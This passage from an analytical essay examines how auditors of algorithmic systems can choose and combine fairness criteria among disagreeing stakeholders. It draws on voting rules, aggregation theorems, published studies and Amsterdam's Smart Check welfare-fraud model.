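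Researchers have also tried to infer weights from the public's judgments of a real system. Telukunta, Rao and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Social Fairness Preferences from Non-Expert Stakeholder Opinions in Kidney Placement*, asked people to rate a model that predicts how likely a deceased donor's kidney is to be accepted for a particular patient. They recruited 85 people online and used the answers of 75. Each person saw ten cases, each with one donor, ten possible recipients, the model's predictions and the surgeons' actual decisions. Participants rated the model's fairness from 1 to 7, first overall and then by age, gender and race.

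The researchers assumed that people judge fairness by adding up the model's gaps on six criteria:

ψ = β₁φ₁ + β₂φ₂ + … + β₆φ₆

Each φ is the difference between two groups' rates, from −1 to 1, and the β weights add up to 1. A total of 0 means the model seems perfectly fair. Because people may be unsure of their preferences, ψ gives a probability for each of the seven possible ratings. An algorithm then searched for the one set of weights whose predictions came closest to everyone's actual ratings.

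| Criterion | Weight for age | Weight for gender | Weight for race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal accuracy | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Equal false positive rates | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| Demographic parity | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| Predictive parity | 0 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Equal false negative rates | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Equal opportunity | 0.007 | 0 | 0 |

Telukunta and colleagues conclude that the public cares most about equal accuracy and very little about equal opportunity, and that people found the model reasonably fair. But these weights could also reflect trust in the model, which did well on equal accuracy and badly on equal opportunity, with gaps of about 0.5 for age and gender. If someone rated the model highly simply because they trusted it, this method would classify them as caring about equal accuracy and not about equal opportunity. Showing people several models with different strengths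 would help separate the two explanations.

The formula also lets gaps in opposite directions cancel out, so a model that favours men on one criterion and women on another can appear perfectly fair. Equal opportunity and equal false negative rates are the same requirement, since the true positive and false negative rates add up to 1. The gaps in these two rates always have opposite signs, so weight on one offsets weight on the other.

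The cases were also small. In the paper's printed example, only one of the ten patients received a transplant, so a true positive rate can be calculated for women but not for men. The algorithm also failed to converge properly when it started from equal weights, although it converged when it started from random ones. The study is therefore better evidence that the calculation is possible than that the public holds these preferences.

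### Protecting minorities

A single set of weights hides disagreement. If 60% of people want more approvals in group B and 40% want fewer, the average favors more approvals, and the minority loses every time. *The End Justifies the Mean* (Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem for rules that rank items by a weighted score. Each person's weights form a vector, and if two groups' vectors point in opposite directions, their average points in the majority's direction.

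Baharav and colleagues propose the angular mean, which is the arrow with the smallest sum of squared angles to the groups' arrows, weighted by group size. In this example, it lies 72 degrees from the majority's arrow and 108 degrees from the minority's. If the items are spread evenly in all directions, the majority then agrees with 60% of the pairwise rankings and the minority with 40%. Baharav and colleagues prove that, under this assumption, every group gets at least its proportional share of agreement over time.

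A compromise arrow 72 degrees from the majority's view gives most of its weight to some other feature, possibly one that neither group cares about. The method suits rules that people use repeatedly, but an audit may involve only one verdict. In three sets of real preference data, people's views were similar enough that even ordinary averaging gave every group its share. The angular mean did clearly better only after the researchers selected more divided groups.

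The proportional veto core is more useful for making a single choice. Hervé Moulin proposed it, and Alamdari and colleagues adapt it to choosing how an AI system should behave. A group with x% of the voters can veto about x% of the options. More precisely, a group with 40% of the voters blocks an option if its members all prefer more than 60% of the options to it. For a group with 60% of the voters, the threshold is 40%. The core consists of the options that no group blocks.

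Suppose a panel must choose a minimum impact ratio of 0.70, 0.75, 0.80, 0.85 or 0.90. Lenders hold 60% of the seats and want it as low as possible, while borrowers hold 40% and want it as high as possible. A majority vote gives 0.70. Under the proportional veto, the borrowers can block 0.70, the outcome they like least, even though they are a minority. Lenders block 0.85 and 0.90, which leaves 0.75 and 0.80.

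The list of options is again a weak point, because a veto protects a minority only if the majority cannot fill the list with extreme proposals. If lenders get 0.60 and 0.65 added to the list, borrowers use up their veto on those two and can no longer block 0.70. Lenders can then block everything from 0.75 upwards, which leaves 0.70 as the only option.

### Seats and weights for each group

All of these rules require a decision about how much each party counts. *Participatory Approaches in AI Development and Governance* (2024) notes that the choice between equal and weighted votes has to come before any vote, and that weights based on a stakeholder's importance are subjective.

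One extra seat on a panel can decide which criterion wins. Suppose a panel of ten uses the Borda count on the original three criteria, and every member votes as their party does. If the developer has four seats and the regulator and borrowers have three each, predictive parity wins with 11 points, ahead of equalized odds with 10 and demographic parity with 9. If the fourth seat goes to the regulator instead, demographic parity wins, and if it goes to the borrowers, equalized odds wins.

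How an auditor defines the groups also affects the result. If refused applicants and current borrowers count as separate parties but share a ranking, equalized odds wins with five points, against four for demographic parity and three for predictive parity. Counting individuals equally would give a lender's thousands of applicants almost all the votes, while counting organisations equally would give the lender as much say as all the applicants together.

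In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) let stakeholders set the weights themselves. They worked with 412 Food Rescue, a non-profit that passes surplus food from shops and caterers to organisations that feed people. Staff, volunteers, donors and recipient organisations each helped build a model of their own views on who should get a donation. These models ranked the possible recipients for every donation, and the Borda count combined the rankings.

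All but one participant thought that a group's weight should depend on its role. On average they gave 46% to the non-profit's staff, 24% to recipient organisations, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors. Most considered the staff the best informed, and even donors accepted a low weight because their involvement ends when the food leaves. Three staff members shared 46 votes out of 100, about 15 each, while each recipient organisation had fewer than five. The people who ate the food had no votes, and staff at the recipient organisations spoke for them.

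These weights have more authority than weights chosen by an outsider, because the groups bound by them helped set them. But an audit would need to divide the vote differently. The best-informed party is usually the developer, and giving 46% of the vote to the company being audited would defeat much of the purpose of an independent audit.

A group's weight also does not equal its influence. Suppose the four groups had voted as blocs under simple majority rule. The staff, with 46%, would have needed the support of any one other group to win, and the other three could have won without the staff only by voting together. Recipient organisations, with 24%, would therefore have had no more power than donors, with 11%.

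Weighted scores have a similar problem. Rahman, Pan and Foulds (2025), in *A Unifying Human-Centered AI Fairness Framework*, trained models on the COMPAS data while varying the weights on two criteria. They assumed that public safety advocates would want one criterion, similar predictions for reoffenders with similar records whatever their race, and that civil rights organisations would want the other, similar average predictions for each racial group. A score of 1 means parity.

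| Weight on the public safety criterion | Public safety score | Civil rights score |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| 50% | 0.70 | 0.92 |
| 10% | 0.68 | 0.94 |

Equal weights gave the civil rights score three-fifths of the available improvement but the public safety score only a quarter. Rahman and colleagues took these preferences from the literature and did not ask either group. The models' reported accuracy of 93% to 96% is surprisingly high, since models trained on these data usually get about two-thirds of cases right. Some input may have revealed the outcome, so the exact figures deserve little trust.

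An auditor can reduce the arbitrariness by fixing the weights before anyone sees a result and publishing how much the weights would have to change to alter that result. In the comparison of the two loan models, if the other two parties split the remaining weight equally, the variant wins on one scale only when the developer has more than 35% of the weight, and on the other only when it has more than 63%. Equal weights would give the developer about 33%, so anyone who favors them can accept the result without deciding which scale is right.

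## The shared objectives that combining methods assume

Expert panels, votes and weighted sums all combine several answers into one. This can bring everyone closer to the truth when the parties to an audit want the same thing and disagree about the facts, but when they want different things, there may be no true answer to find.

### Disagreements about facts, weights and objectives

Two stakeholders can disagree about the loan model for different reasons. They may have the same objective but disagree about a fact, such as how many refused applicants would have repaid. They may agree that wrongful refusals and defaults both matter but weigh them differently. Or they may have different objectives. For example, a lender may want to judge applicants only by whether they will repay, while a civil rights group may want lending to make up for past exclusion.

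| Disagreement about | Example | Can evidence settle it? | Suitable methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | How many refused applicants would have repaid | Yes, at least in principle | Experiments, structured elicitation, opinion pools |
| Weights | Whether a default is worse for a borrower than a refusal | Only in part | Metric elicitation, averaging, a vote on a single number |
| Objectives | Whether lending should make up for past exclusion | No | Legislation, bargaining, a ruling by an agreed authority |

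Averaging makes sense for weights because the parties all care about the same things and disagree only about how much each matters. If one thinks a default is twice as bad as a refusal and another thinks it is four times as bad, each will usually prefer three to the other's figure. They can accept three as a compromise even though nobody has shown it to be correct. The distinction between weights and objectives isn't sharp, since a party that gives an objective almost no weight hardly shares it.

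Misjudging the kind of disagreement wastes effort. If one expert thinks that 28 refused applicants would have repaid and another thinks 112, splitting the difference at 70 is less useful than approving a random sample of such applicants and counting how many repay. A lender can make the opposite mistake by paying for a study of repayment records to persuade a civil rights group that doesn't dispute them.

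### The Condorcet jury theorem

Condorcet's argument for majority decisions, now called the jury theorem, applies to disagreements about facts. Suppose three experts vote on whether more than 5% of the refused applicants in group B would have repaid. Each is right 60% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right if all three are right or if exactly two are:

0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.216 + 0.432 = 0.648

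The majority is therefore right 64.8% of the time, a little more often than any one expert. With 11 such experts the figure is about 75%, and with 101 it is about 98%. But if each expert is right only 40% of the time, a majority of three is right 35.2% of the time, and a larger panel is right even less often. The gains from adding experts also depend on their making errors independently. If they all rely on the same dossier from the lender and repeat its mistakes, a hundred experts are no more accurate than one.

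The theorem also assumes that the correct answer is the same for every voter. Suppose the three vote on whether to test equalized odds or demographic parity, and the "right" choice for each voter is the criterion that serves their own interests. Demographic parity is better for two of them, equalized odds is better for the third, and each has a 60% chance of identifying the better one for themselves. Demographic parity then wins about 55% of the time. If all three judge their interests perfectly, it wins every time and the third voter always loses. Better-informed voters make the majority more likely to get what it wants, but this doesn't show that the chosen criterion is fair.

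Even on a question of fact, unanimous experts can mislead an auditor who combines their answers without asking for their evidence. Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, gives an example with an urn that holds many black balls and a few white ones. Two people each draw a ball, look at it and put it back, without seeing the other's ball. An observer then asks each how likely it is that they drew an even number of white balls in total.

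Suppose 10% of the balls are white. Someone who drew a white ball thinks an even total has a 10% chance, because the other person must also have drawn white. Someone who drew a black ball puts the chance at 90%. If both people answer 10%, any average of their answers is 10%. But the observer can work out that both drew white balls, so the total is two, which is even. If the two people hear each other's answers, they will reach the same conclusion. Expert panels therefore have good reason to discuss their evidence before giving final estimates, as the IDEA protocol requires.

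### Treating each person's view as a noisy reading of society's

Some methods apply the same reasoning to values, assuming that society has a single view of fairness and that each person's answers reflect it with some error. *A Human-in-the-loop Framework* (Yaghini, Krause and Heidari, 2021) compares this approach with ordinary averaging.

Their framework builds on Heidari's earlier work on equality of opportunity. It requires equally deserving people to have the same prospects whatever their circumstances, meaning features such as race that should not affect the outcome:

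F(u | c, d) = F(u | c′, d)

Here F is the distribution of the benefit u that people receive from the decision, d is their level of desert, and c and c′ are any two sets of circumstances.

The researchers recruited 90 people online and asked each 55 questions about hypothetical defendants based on the COMPAS data. Participants said which features could justify different treatment, which of two defendants deserved more leniency, and which benefited more from the algorithm's decision. The researchers used the answers to estimate how much weight each person gave each feature. On average, a felony charge counted against a defendant slightly more than actually reoffending did, with weights of −0.46 and −0.41. Equalized odds takes account of reoffending but not of the charge.

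One way to combine the participants' views resembles a vote. A feature counts as a circumstance if more than half of the participants say so, and the weights for desert and benefit are simple averages. The alternative, a hierarchical model, estimates everyone's weights together with a single set for society, under this constraint:

‖δₚ − δ‖ ≤ λ

δₚ stands for the weights of person p, δ for society's weights, and λ for the greatest distance allowed between them. The two methods gave broadly similar results, except that the hierarchical model put much more weight on a defendant's earlier convictions. Yaghini and colleagues expected this, because the model concentrates on points of agreement and most participants thought that a long record made a defendant less deserving of leniency.

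The hierarchical model suits people trying to apply the same standard, such as lawyers interpreting one statute. If there is no common view, the model still produces one, and whoever chooses λ decides in advance how much disagreement to treat as error. Suppose half of the participants give youth a weight of +0.5 as a reason for leniency and the other half give it −0.5. With λ set at 0.2, the model sets society's weight at zero, which matches no participant's view, and shrinks the two groups' weights to +0.2 and −0.2.

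The study shows signs of real disagreement. Participants under 40 gave youth a weight of 0.18, while older ones gave it −0.03. Liberals weighted a defendant being non-white at 0.16 in favour of leniency, and conservatives at 0.01. These groups were small, but random error would not normally vary with age or politics.

Larger surveys on a related question found a similar split. According to the Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* (2025), researchers asked more than 3,200 people in the United States and Britain whether they would accept a higher risk of wrongful rejection in return for faster welfare decisions by AI. People who received benefits were significantly less willing than others. Those who did not receive benefits overestimated how much recipients trusted AI, even when the researchers paid them for accurate guesses. Only about a fifth of the American sample received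 benefits, so its average mostly reflects people the system would not assess.

An auditor can present a simple average as a compromise, so averaging doesn't require society to have a single view. But the auditor then has to justify counting everyone equally. Yaghini and colleagues say that a simple majority should not determine a minority's rights, and that stakeholders should decide together how much weight to give each side's opinion.

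### Pooling beliefs and values separately

Most disputes over a criterion involve both facts and values, so an auditor might try to handle the two separately. Experts would supply the probabilities, stakeholders would supply the values, and the auditor would choose the criterion with the highest expected value.

There is a mathematical obstacle to this plan when everyone involved has both beliefs and values. Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*, considered procedures in which the group's beliefs depend only on its members' beliefs, and the group's values depend only on its members' values. They also required the group to adopt any belief that all its members share, and never to choose an option when everyone prefers another. The only procedures that always meet these conditions let one person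 dictate the group's beliefs.

Mongin published a related theorem in 1995. It assumes only that the group maximises expected utility, as its members do, and respects their unanimous preferences. The group need not combine beliefs and values separately. If the members' beliefs and values differ enough, the group must take either its probabilities or its utilities from a single person. If it must also respect unanimous indifference, no procedure can meet all these conditions.

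To see where the conflict comes from, suppose an auditor can test either equalized odds or demographic parity, and both parties assign a value of 0 to testing demographic parity. The value of testing equalized odds depends on whether the labels (the recorded and presumed repayment outcomes) are reliable.

The developer thinks the labels are probably reliable, in which case the test would give it useful information about its model. If they are not, the model could fail publicly because of bad records. The affected group thinks the labels are probably unreliable and hopes the test would expose the errors. If the labels are reliable, it fears the test would make a large gap in approvals look legitimate.

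| | Developer | Affected group | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that the labels are reliable | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Value of testing equalized odds if they are | +1 | −3 | −1 |
| Value of testing equalized odds if they are not | −3 | +1 | −1 |
| Expected value | +0.6 | +0.6 | −1 |

The developer expects equalized odds to be worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−3) = +0.6, and the affected group expects 0.1 × (−3) + 0.9 × 1 = +0.6, so both prefer it to demographic parity. But if the auditor averages their beliefs and averages their values, equalized odds is worth −1, and the auditor should choose demographic parity.

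Unequal weights remove the conflict only if one party has nearly all the weight. If the developer's share of the weight is t for both beliefs and values, the expected value of testing equalized odds is 6.4t² − 6.4t + 0.6, which is positive only if t is above about 90% or below about 10%.

Combining the beliefs in a different way does not help here either. The logarithmic pool, which multiplies probabilities instead of averaging them, also gives 0.5. It does have an advantage when new evidence arrives, however. Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, proves that a group can both maximise expected utility and update its beliefs by Bayes's rule, but only if it averages values linearly and combines beliefs geometrically, as the logarithmic pool does. (The proof also assumes continuity and a minimal respect for unanimity.)

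Suppose new evidence arrives that is three times as likely if the labels are reliable. The developer's probability rises from 0.9 to 0.96 and the affected group's from 0.1 to 0.25, so the average is 0.61. If the auditor had averaged the probabilities first and then updated, the result would have been 0.75. The logarithmic pool gives 0.75 in either order. An auditor who uses the linear pool should therefore wait for all the evidence before averaging.

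### Whether unanimous agreement should bind an auditor

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, argue that society need not follow a unanimous preference that rests on contradictory beliefs. They imagine two men who agree to fight a duel. Each values winning at 1, calling it off at 0 and dying at −5, so he prefers to fight only if he thinks his chance of winning is above five in six. Both men think so, and at least one must be wrong. The researchers conclude only that the men's agreement does not justify the duel, not that society should forbid it.

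They propose requiring society to respect unanimity only when everyone agrees on the relevant probabilities. Under this narrower condition, the impossibility disappears, and society's beliefs and values can both be weighted sums of its members'. In the audit example, the parties disagree about the labels, so the condition does not require the auditor to test equalized odds.

Mongin calls agreement for opposite reasons "spurious unanimity" and argues that it can occur even when everyone accepts the same facts. Suppose everyone in a poor country knows that a new bridge will make life easier and destroy the traditional way of life. One group wants the easier life and dislikes the loss of tradition, while the other wants the tradition gone and dislikes the easier life. Both support the bridge because each thinks the effect it likes outweighs the one it dislikes. Mongin holds that their agreement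 gives an outside observer no reason to favour the bridge, since the observer would have to take a side on which effect is good.

The parties' choice deserves some weight, though. If a developer and a borrowers' group both want equalized odds, an auditor who insists on demographic parity is overruling everyone who hired it. Contracts between people with different expectations are also common. For example, a buyer and a seller of shares often disagree about where the price is going, and this doesn't make the sale invalid.

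Nehring (2005) argues in *The (Im)Possibility of a Paretian Rational* that the case for respecting unanimity is strong when a group decides about its own interests, but weak when its members share responsibility for a decision, as judges do. His example is a court that must award damages if the defendant had a duty of care, was negligent and caused the harm. Each of three judges rejects a different condition and accepts the other two. All three would therefore refuse damages, but a majority accepts each condition, so a court that votes on the conditions separately must award damages.

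The same thing could happen to an audit panel that fails a model only if the gap exceeds the tolerance, the records are reliable and no valid factor explains the gap. Requiring more than two-thirds support for each condition would prevent it. But Nehring found that the problem is harder to avoid under more complicated rules. For example, if a model passes by meeting at least two of four criteria and the panel votes on each criterion separately, the result can contradict the members' unanimous verdict unless one member decides everything.

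An audit that only the two parties will use is close to Nehring's case of self-interest, and their agreement is enough reason to run the test they want. But in a third-party audit, the auditor usually tells outsiders, including applicants who had no part in that agreement, that a model is or isn't fair. The auditor is responsible for that claim and cannot justify it by saying that the two parties agreed to the test because they disagreed about the records.

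Before relying on an agreement, the auditor can ask each party whether it would still agree if it accepted the other's view of the facts. In the example, the developer wants equalized odds only if the labels are more than 75% likely to be reliable, and the affected group wants it only if they are less than 25% likely to be. No single estimate satisfies both conditions, so if evidence led the parties to the same estimate, at least one would stop supporting equalized odds.

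### A common scale between people

Suppose both parties accept new evidence that the labels are 90% likely to be reliable. The developer still values testing equalized odds at +0.6, but the affected group now values it at 0.9 × (−3) + 0.1 × 1 = −2.6. The sum is −2.0, so adding utilities favours demographic parity.

However, expected utility theory gives the auditor no way to compare the two numbers. As Mongin notes, a person's choices determine their utilities only up to a positive affine transformation: multiplying all the utilities by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, leaves every choice the same. If the developer's values were +5 and −15 instead of +1 and −3, it would make the same decisions, but the sum would be +3.0 − 2.6 = +0.4 and equalized odds would win. Harsanyi's theorem does not solve this problem, because it does not specify the weights.

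The parties therefore need to agree on a common scale as well as on adding. Counting people is often a better scale than money, because a bank can pay far more than a refused applicant to get its way even if it doesn't care more. The parties could compare how many creditworthy applicants each criterion would leave without a loan, and how many borrowers would default. They would still have to decide how many refusals are as bad as one default, but they would be arguing about consequences that both can observe.

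Such a scale cannot help if one party thinks the other's gains should not count at all. A borrower may accept that a lender profits from a stricter model but deny that this profit is any reason to refuse a creditworthy person.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam chose a fairness criterion carefully and still failed to satisfy the people it had consulted, because they objected to the project itself. The city began designing Smart Check in 2019 to decide which welfare applications investigators should examine. It wanted fewer investigations, with a larger share of them finding real problems. The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. The model gave each application a risk score based on 15 characteristics, such as assets and earlier benefits, and did not use gender, nationality or age.

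An investigation can be distressing even if it finds nothing. Officials may ask for bank statements, summon applicants to meetings or visit their homes, and this can delay payments. The city therefore decided that each group should bear an equal burden of wrongful investigations. It measured this burden by dividing the number of people wrongly flagged in a group by the number of applicants in that group. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* calls this the false positive share. The newsroom, which analysed the model and its results, gives these figures for the first version.

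| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of applicants who did not need investigating | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.60% | 33.33% |

Non-Dutch applicants do worse on the measures in the first three rows, and Dutch applicants do worse on the last. The city rejected that last measure because it thought the measure focused on the efficiency of investigations rather than their effect on vulnerable groups.

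The city's criterion is also weaker than equal false positive rates, shown in the third row. Based on the figures, about 47% of the Dutch applications and 60% of the non-Dutch ones deserved investigation. If the city had lowered the non-Dutch burden to 13.70% of all non-Dutch applicants, a non-Dutch applicant who had done nothing wrong would still have had a 34% chance of being flagged, compared with 26% for a Dutch one.

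In the autumn of 2021 the city presented its plan to the Participation Council, a 15-member advisory committee that included benefit recipients and their advocates. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes what followed. The council's comments led the city to use fewer variables and to drop some that might cause bias, including age. But in March 2022, after two more meetings, the council wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and that the city should stop it. It said that using an algorithm was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

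The city went ahead, and its first tests, in May 2022, showed that the model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. To correct this, the data scientists reweighted the training data. Among past applications that had deserved investigation, they gave less weight to those from non-Western applicants and more to those from Western applicants. Among applications that had not deserved it, they did the opposite. The false positive shares of the two groups became almost equal, but Lighthouse Reports found that the gap between them in the share of flags that were wrong grew substantially. The gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and other applicants also widened.

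The city then piloted the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 real applications in 2023. (The city's *Researchworthiness* entry in the Algorithm Register dates the pilot to April through July, while Lighthouse Reports dates it to June through August.) The bias returned in the opposite direction, with Dutch applicants now more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more likely than men. The model also flagged more people than caseworkers did and was no better at finding applications that needed investigating. In November 2023 the official in charge of social affairs ended the project, which had cost roughly €500,000.

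The council objected to the city using an algorithm to pick out people for investigation when so few had committed fraud. A different fairness criterion might have changed the test result, but it could not have resolved that objection. Every criterion the city considered compares groups, so a model can satisfy it whether it wrongly investigates 4% of every group or 40%. A fairer model would have addressed part of the council's concern, since one member, Anke van der Vliet, said the risk of discrimination was among its reasons for objecting, but it would not have made the project proportionate.

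The city replied, reasonably, that stopping would not be neutral. Its own analysis found that human caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, and the city went back to relying on caseworkers when the project ended. Van der Vliet said that the council had always considered the existing system discriminatory too. Both sides wanted fewer wrongful investigations, but the city hoped to achieve this by choosing its targets better, while van der Vliet and other advocates wanted the city to address the cost of living and its distrust of people on welfare.

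The city later cited Smart Check as an example of citizen participation. openresearch.amsterdam's *Guidelines for citizen participation on AI* credits the council with "valuable input" on the algorithm's design and use, but leaves out the council's request to stop. An auditor who read only this account could easily conclude that the people affected helped choose the criterion.

### How to test whether an objective is shared

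Before any testing, an auditor can ask each party which findings would change its mind. A lender might say it would give up equalized odds if a trial showed that more than a fifth of refused applicants in group B would have repaid. A civil rights organization might say it would want demographic parity even if the records were perfect. Evidence can change the lender's choice, which depends on a fact, but the organization's choice rests on an objective that the lender may not share.

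Amsterdam's pilot was meant to test whether the Smart Check model was unbiased and outperformed caseworkers. The city stopped the pilot when the model failed on both counts, so evidence could change the city's decision. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the whole council would ever have supported Smart Check, and he attributed this to emotion. An equally good explanation is that the council's objection did not depend on test results.

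The auditor should first ask each party whether they would accept the model if it met their preferred criterion exactly. Anyone who says no is objecting to something other than the criterion. If the auditor offers only a list of criteria, that person may choose one out of politeness or to limit the harm from a model they oppose.

An auditor who has enough of the parties' answers about particular cases can also test statistically for a shared objective. The auditor estimates one set of weights for everyone and a separate set for each party, then checks which predicts new answers better. If the separate weights do no better, the differences between the parties may well be noise. If they do much better, the parties probably don't hold a single view, although they might still share an objective and weigh its parts differently.

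All of these tests depend on honest answers. A developer can claim that evidence would persuade it and then reject every study, and an advocacy group may try to strengthen its bargaining position by insisting that nothing would persuade it. Written answers help, particularly if they include a specific figure and the auditor publishes them before the results come in.

### What to do when the objective is not shared

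The parties may still agree on who should decide. Upstart and its critics let their monitor choose the tests, although they never settled how much accuracy the company should give up.

Elected representatives should usually make the decision when the system belongs to a public body. Amsterdam's city council learned of Smart Check only in the month the pilot was due to begin, after years of work. Elisabeth IJmker, a council member, said that the council was "being informed" and not asked to vote. She thought that what counts as bias and when profiling is justified were questions for politics and ethics, not a checklist. A vote would have given the city authority that a data science team does not have, though it would not have shown that either side was right.

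Whoever consults the public should also say in advance what the consultation can change. Under Amsterdam's own guidelines, officials should be clear from the start about the scope of participation and the role of citizens. If a committee can influence only the choice of variables or criteria, its members should know this before they spend months on the work, and should know who can consider a request to stop.

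An auditor without the power to decide whether a system should exist can still report that people object to it. An auditor of Smart Check could have reported whether the model spread wrongful investigations evenly. Next to that result, the auditor could have noted that the Participation Council had asked the city to end the project, and that no test of the model could settle whether the city should do so.

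## Testing several criteria instead of one

When the parties cannot agree on a criterion, an auditor might test every criterion that any of them backs. This adds little work because most group criteria use the same few counts for each group. It also means no party can complain that the auditor ignored its criterion. But the auditor still has to decide what the results mean together and how large a gap to allow under each criterion, and every extra test adds another chance of a false alarm.

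### Three ways to use the results

The auditor can publish every result without a verdict, fail any model that misses even one criterion, or name a primary criterion in advance and report the others alongside it.

If the audit of the loan model published every result, it would report equal error rates, an impact ratio of 0.68, and repayment rates of 86% and 63% among approved applicants in the two groups. A regulator who already knows which figure matters can use such a report. But the lender will quote the error rates and its critics will quote the impact ratio and repayment rates, much as Northpointe and ProPublica cited different measures for COMPAS, and nobody will have to act on the audit.

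If a model must meet every criterion to pass the audit, each party can veto a pass. Each party also has a reason to add criteria that it expects the model to fail.

Researchers usually name a clinical trial's primary outcome before it starts, so that they cannot later promote whichever outcome looks best. An auditor who named equalized odds as the primary criterion would pass the loan model but print its impact ratio of 0.68 next to the verdict. The parties still have to agree on which criterion comes first, but losing matters less because the losing party's figure is still published.

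### How often the criteria disagree

Mixed results seem to be common. *Fair Enough* (2021) compared 26 fairness metrics on seven data sets and found a median agreement of 62%. The metrics fell into seven clusters of similar measures, so an auditor should not simply count passes. A developer whose model meets one criterion out of three could add four near-copies of that criterion and claim five passes out of seven.

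Alsayed (2026), in *When Fairness Metrics Disagree*, proposes a single number for the disagreement, the Fairness Disagreement Index. For each pair of metrics it takes two quantities:

index = average over all pairs of (½ × D + ½ × R)

D is the average difference between the two metrics' values for each group, with both metrics rescaled to run from 0 to 1. R is the average difference in how the two metrics rank the groups. An index of 0 means perfect agreement, and the index has no fixed maximum.

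Alsayed tested two face recognition models on a public collection of photographs, using false positive rates, false negative rates and accuracy. The disagreement index ranged from 1.10 to 1.14 for FaceNet and from 0.99 to 1.05 for ArcFace, depending on the cut-off. Alsayed calls values above 1 substantial disagreement.

These figures are weak evidence about fairness audits. The photographs came without demographic labels, so Alsayed grouped people by the first letter of their names. Alsayed did not test demographic parity, equalized odds or predictive parity, and reported no confidence intervals.

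The index may also be measuring something trivial. In the study's example, accuracy and the two error rates all rank the four groups in the same order from best to worst. The printed formula still gives about 0.91, because high accuracy is good and high error rates are bad, so the raw rankings run in opposite directions. Reversing accuracy so that a higher number is worse for every metric lowers the index to 0.02.

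### Why passing every criterion is the wrong target

When base rates differ, no useful but imperfect model can exactly meet demographic parity, equalized odds and predictive parity at once. An audit that requires all three would therefore fail almost every lender, and readers would learn nothing about the particular model from the result.

Even a model that passed a long list would not be certifiably fair, according to Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*. They write a criterion as a comparison of averages:

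E[c(X) | G = A] − E[c(X) | G = B] = 0

Each criterion compares the groups' averages of some function of a person's data. For demographic parity, the function is 1 if the model approves the person and 0 otherwise. By the theorem, if the groups' data are distributed differently at all, some comparison will be unequal, however many others are equal. For example, suppose everyone in group A has a credit score of 50, while half of group B scores 40 and half scores 60. The average scores match, but 0% of group A and 50% of group B score above 55. The result also holds for criteria that allow some difference between the averages, provided the groups differ by enough.

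This is a good reason to report which criteria a model met instead of declaring it fair. It is a weaker reason to keep adding tests, because c can be any function of the applicants' data, even one unrelated to the model's decisions, so the comparison that fails may be one that no stakeholder cares about.

### Meeting several criteria within a tolerance

Auditors rarely demand exact equality, and allowing a tolerance makes some combinations of criteria possible. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) used a computer to list the combinations of false positive rate, false negative rate and positive predictive value (PPV) that two groups could have, in steps of one percentage point. Across all pairs of base rates, 3,640 combinations had exactly equal rates in both groups, and 199,314 had rates within ten points of each other. With a tolerance of five points, many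 combinations were possible as long as the base rates differed by less than 20 points.

The base rates in the loan example differ by 30 points, but a model could still meet equalized odds and predictive parity within five points:

| | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repayers approved | 480 of 600 (80%) | 255 of 300 (85%) | 5 points |
| Non-repayers approved | 40 of 400 (10%) | 35 of 700 (5%) | 5 points |
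| Share of approved applicants who repay | 92.3% | 87.9% | 4.4 points |
| All applicants approved | 52% | 29% | 23 points |

To get there, the lender would have to cut its loans to non-repayers from 220 to 75 while approving slightly more repayers, which would take much better predictions than it has. The impact ratio would be 0.56, even lower than the original model's 0.68, so a civil rights group that wants equal approval rates would gain nothing from this compromise.

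Bell and colleagues left demographic parity out of their three criteria, but Hsu, Nandy and colleagues (2022) include it in *Pushing the limits of fairness impossibility*. Their method adjusts a trained model's decisions to satisfy demographic parity, equalized odds and predictive parity as closely as the data allow, and they report improvements on all three with little loss of performance. How closely a model can satisfy all three depends on the base rates. If error rates were exactly equal and base rates were 30 points apart, a lender could keep the approval gap below five points only if it approved repayers less than 17 points more often than non-repayers, and the loan model approves repayers 60 points more often.

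Bell and colleagues also tested, in five real data sets, whether one could select a given number of people and keep all three of their criteria within tolerance without lowering the PPV. Of the 16 combinations of outcome and characteristic in the main results, this was possible for any number of people in eight, for some numbers in six, and never in two. In one of the two failures, the base rates were only 6.4 percentage points apart, at 4.3% for women and 10.7% for men, so a small gap in base rates doesn't guarantee a suitable selection when the outcome is rare. The selections also relied on everyone's true outcome, which a lender doesn't know, so these results show what is arithmetically possible and overstate what a lender could achieve.

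### Who sets the tolerances

Testing all three criteria may not settle the dispute, because the parties can still argue about the tolerance for each one. For example, a lender that cannot keep demographic parity out of the audit can ask for a tolerance of 20 points, which the loan model will pass because its approval gap is 18 points.

Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, audited car insurance prices using quotes that 34 Illinois insurers gave for the same driver in 923 postal districts. After adjusting for local risk and for whether a district was in Chicago, they found that premiums were between $34 and $158 a year higher in districts where at least half of residents were not white than in other districts.

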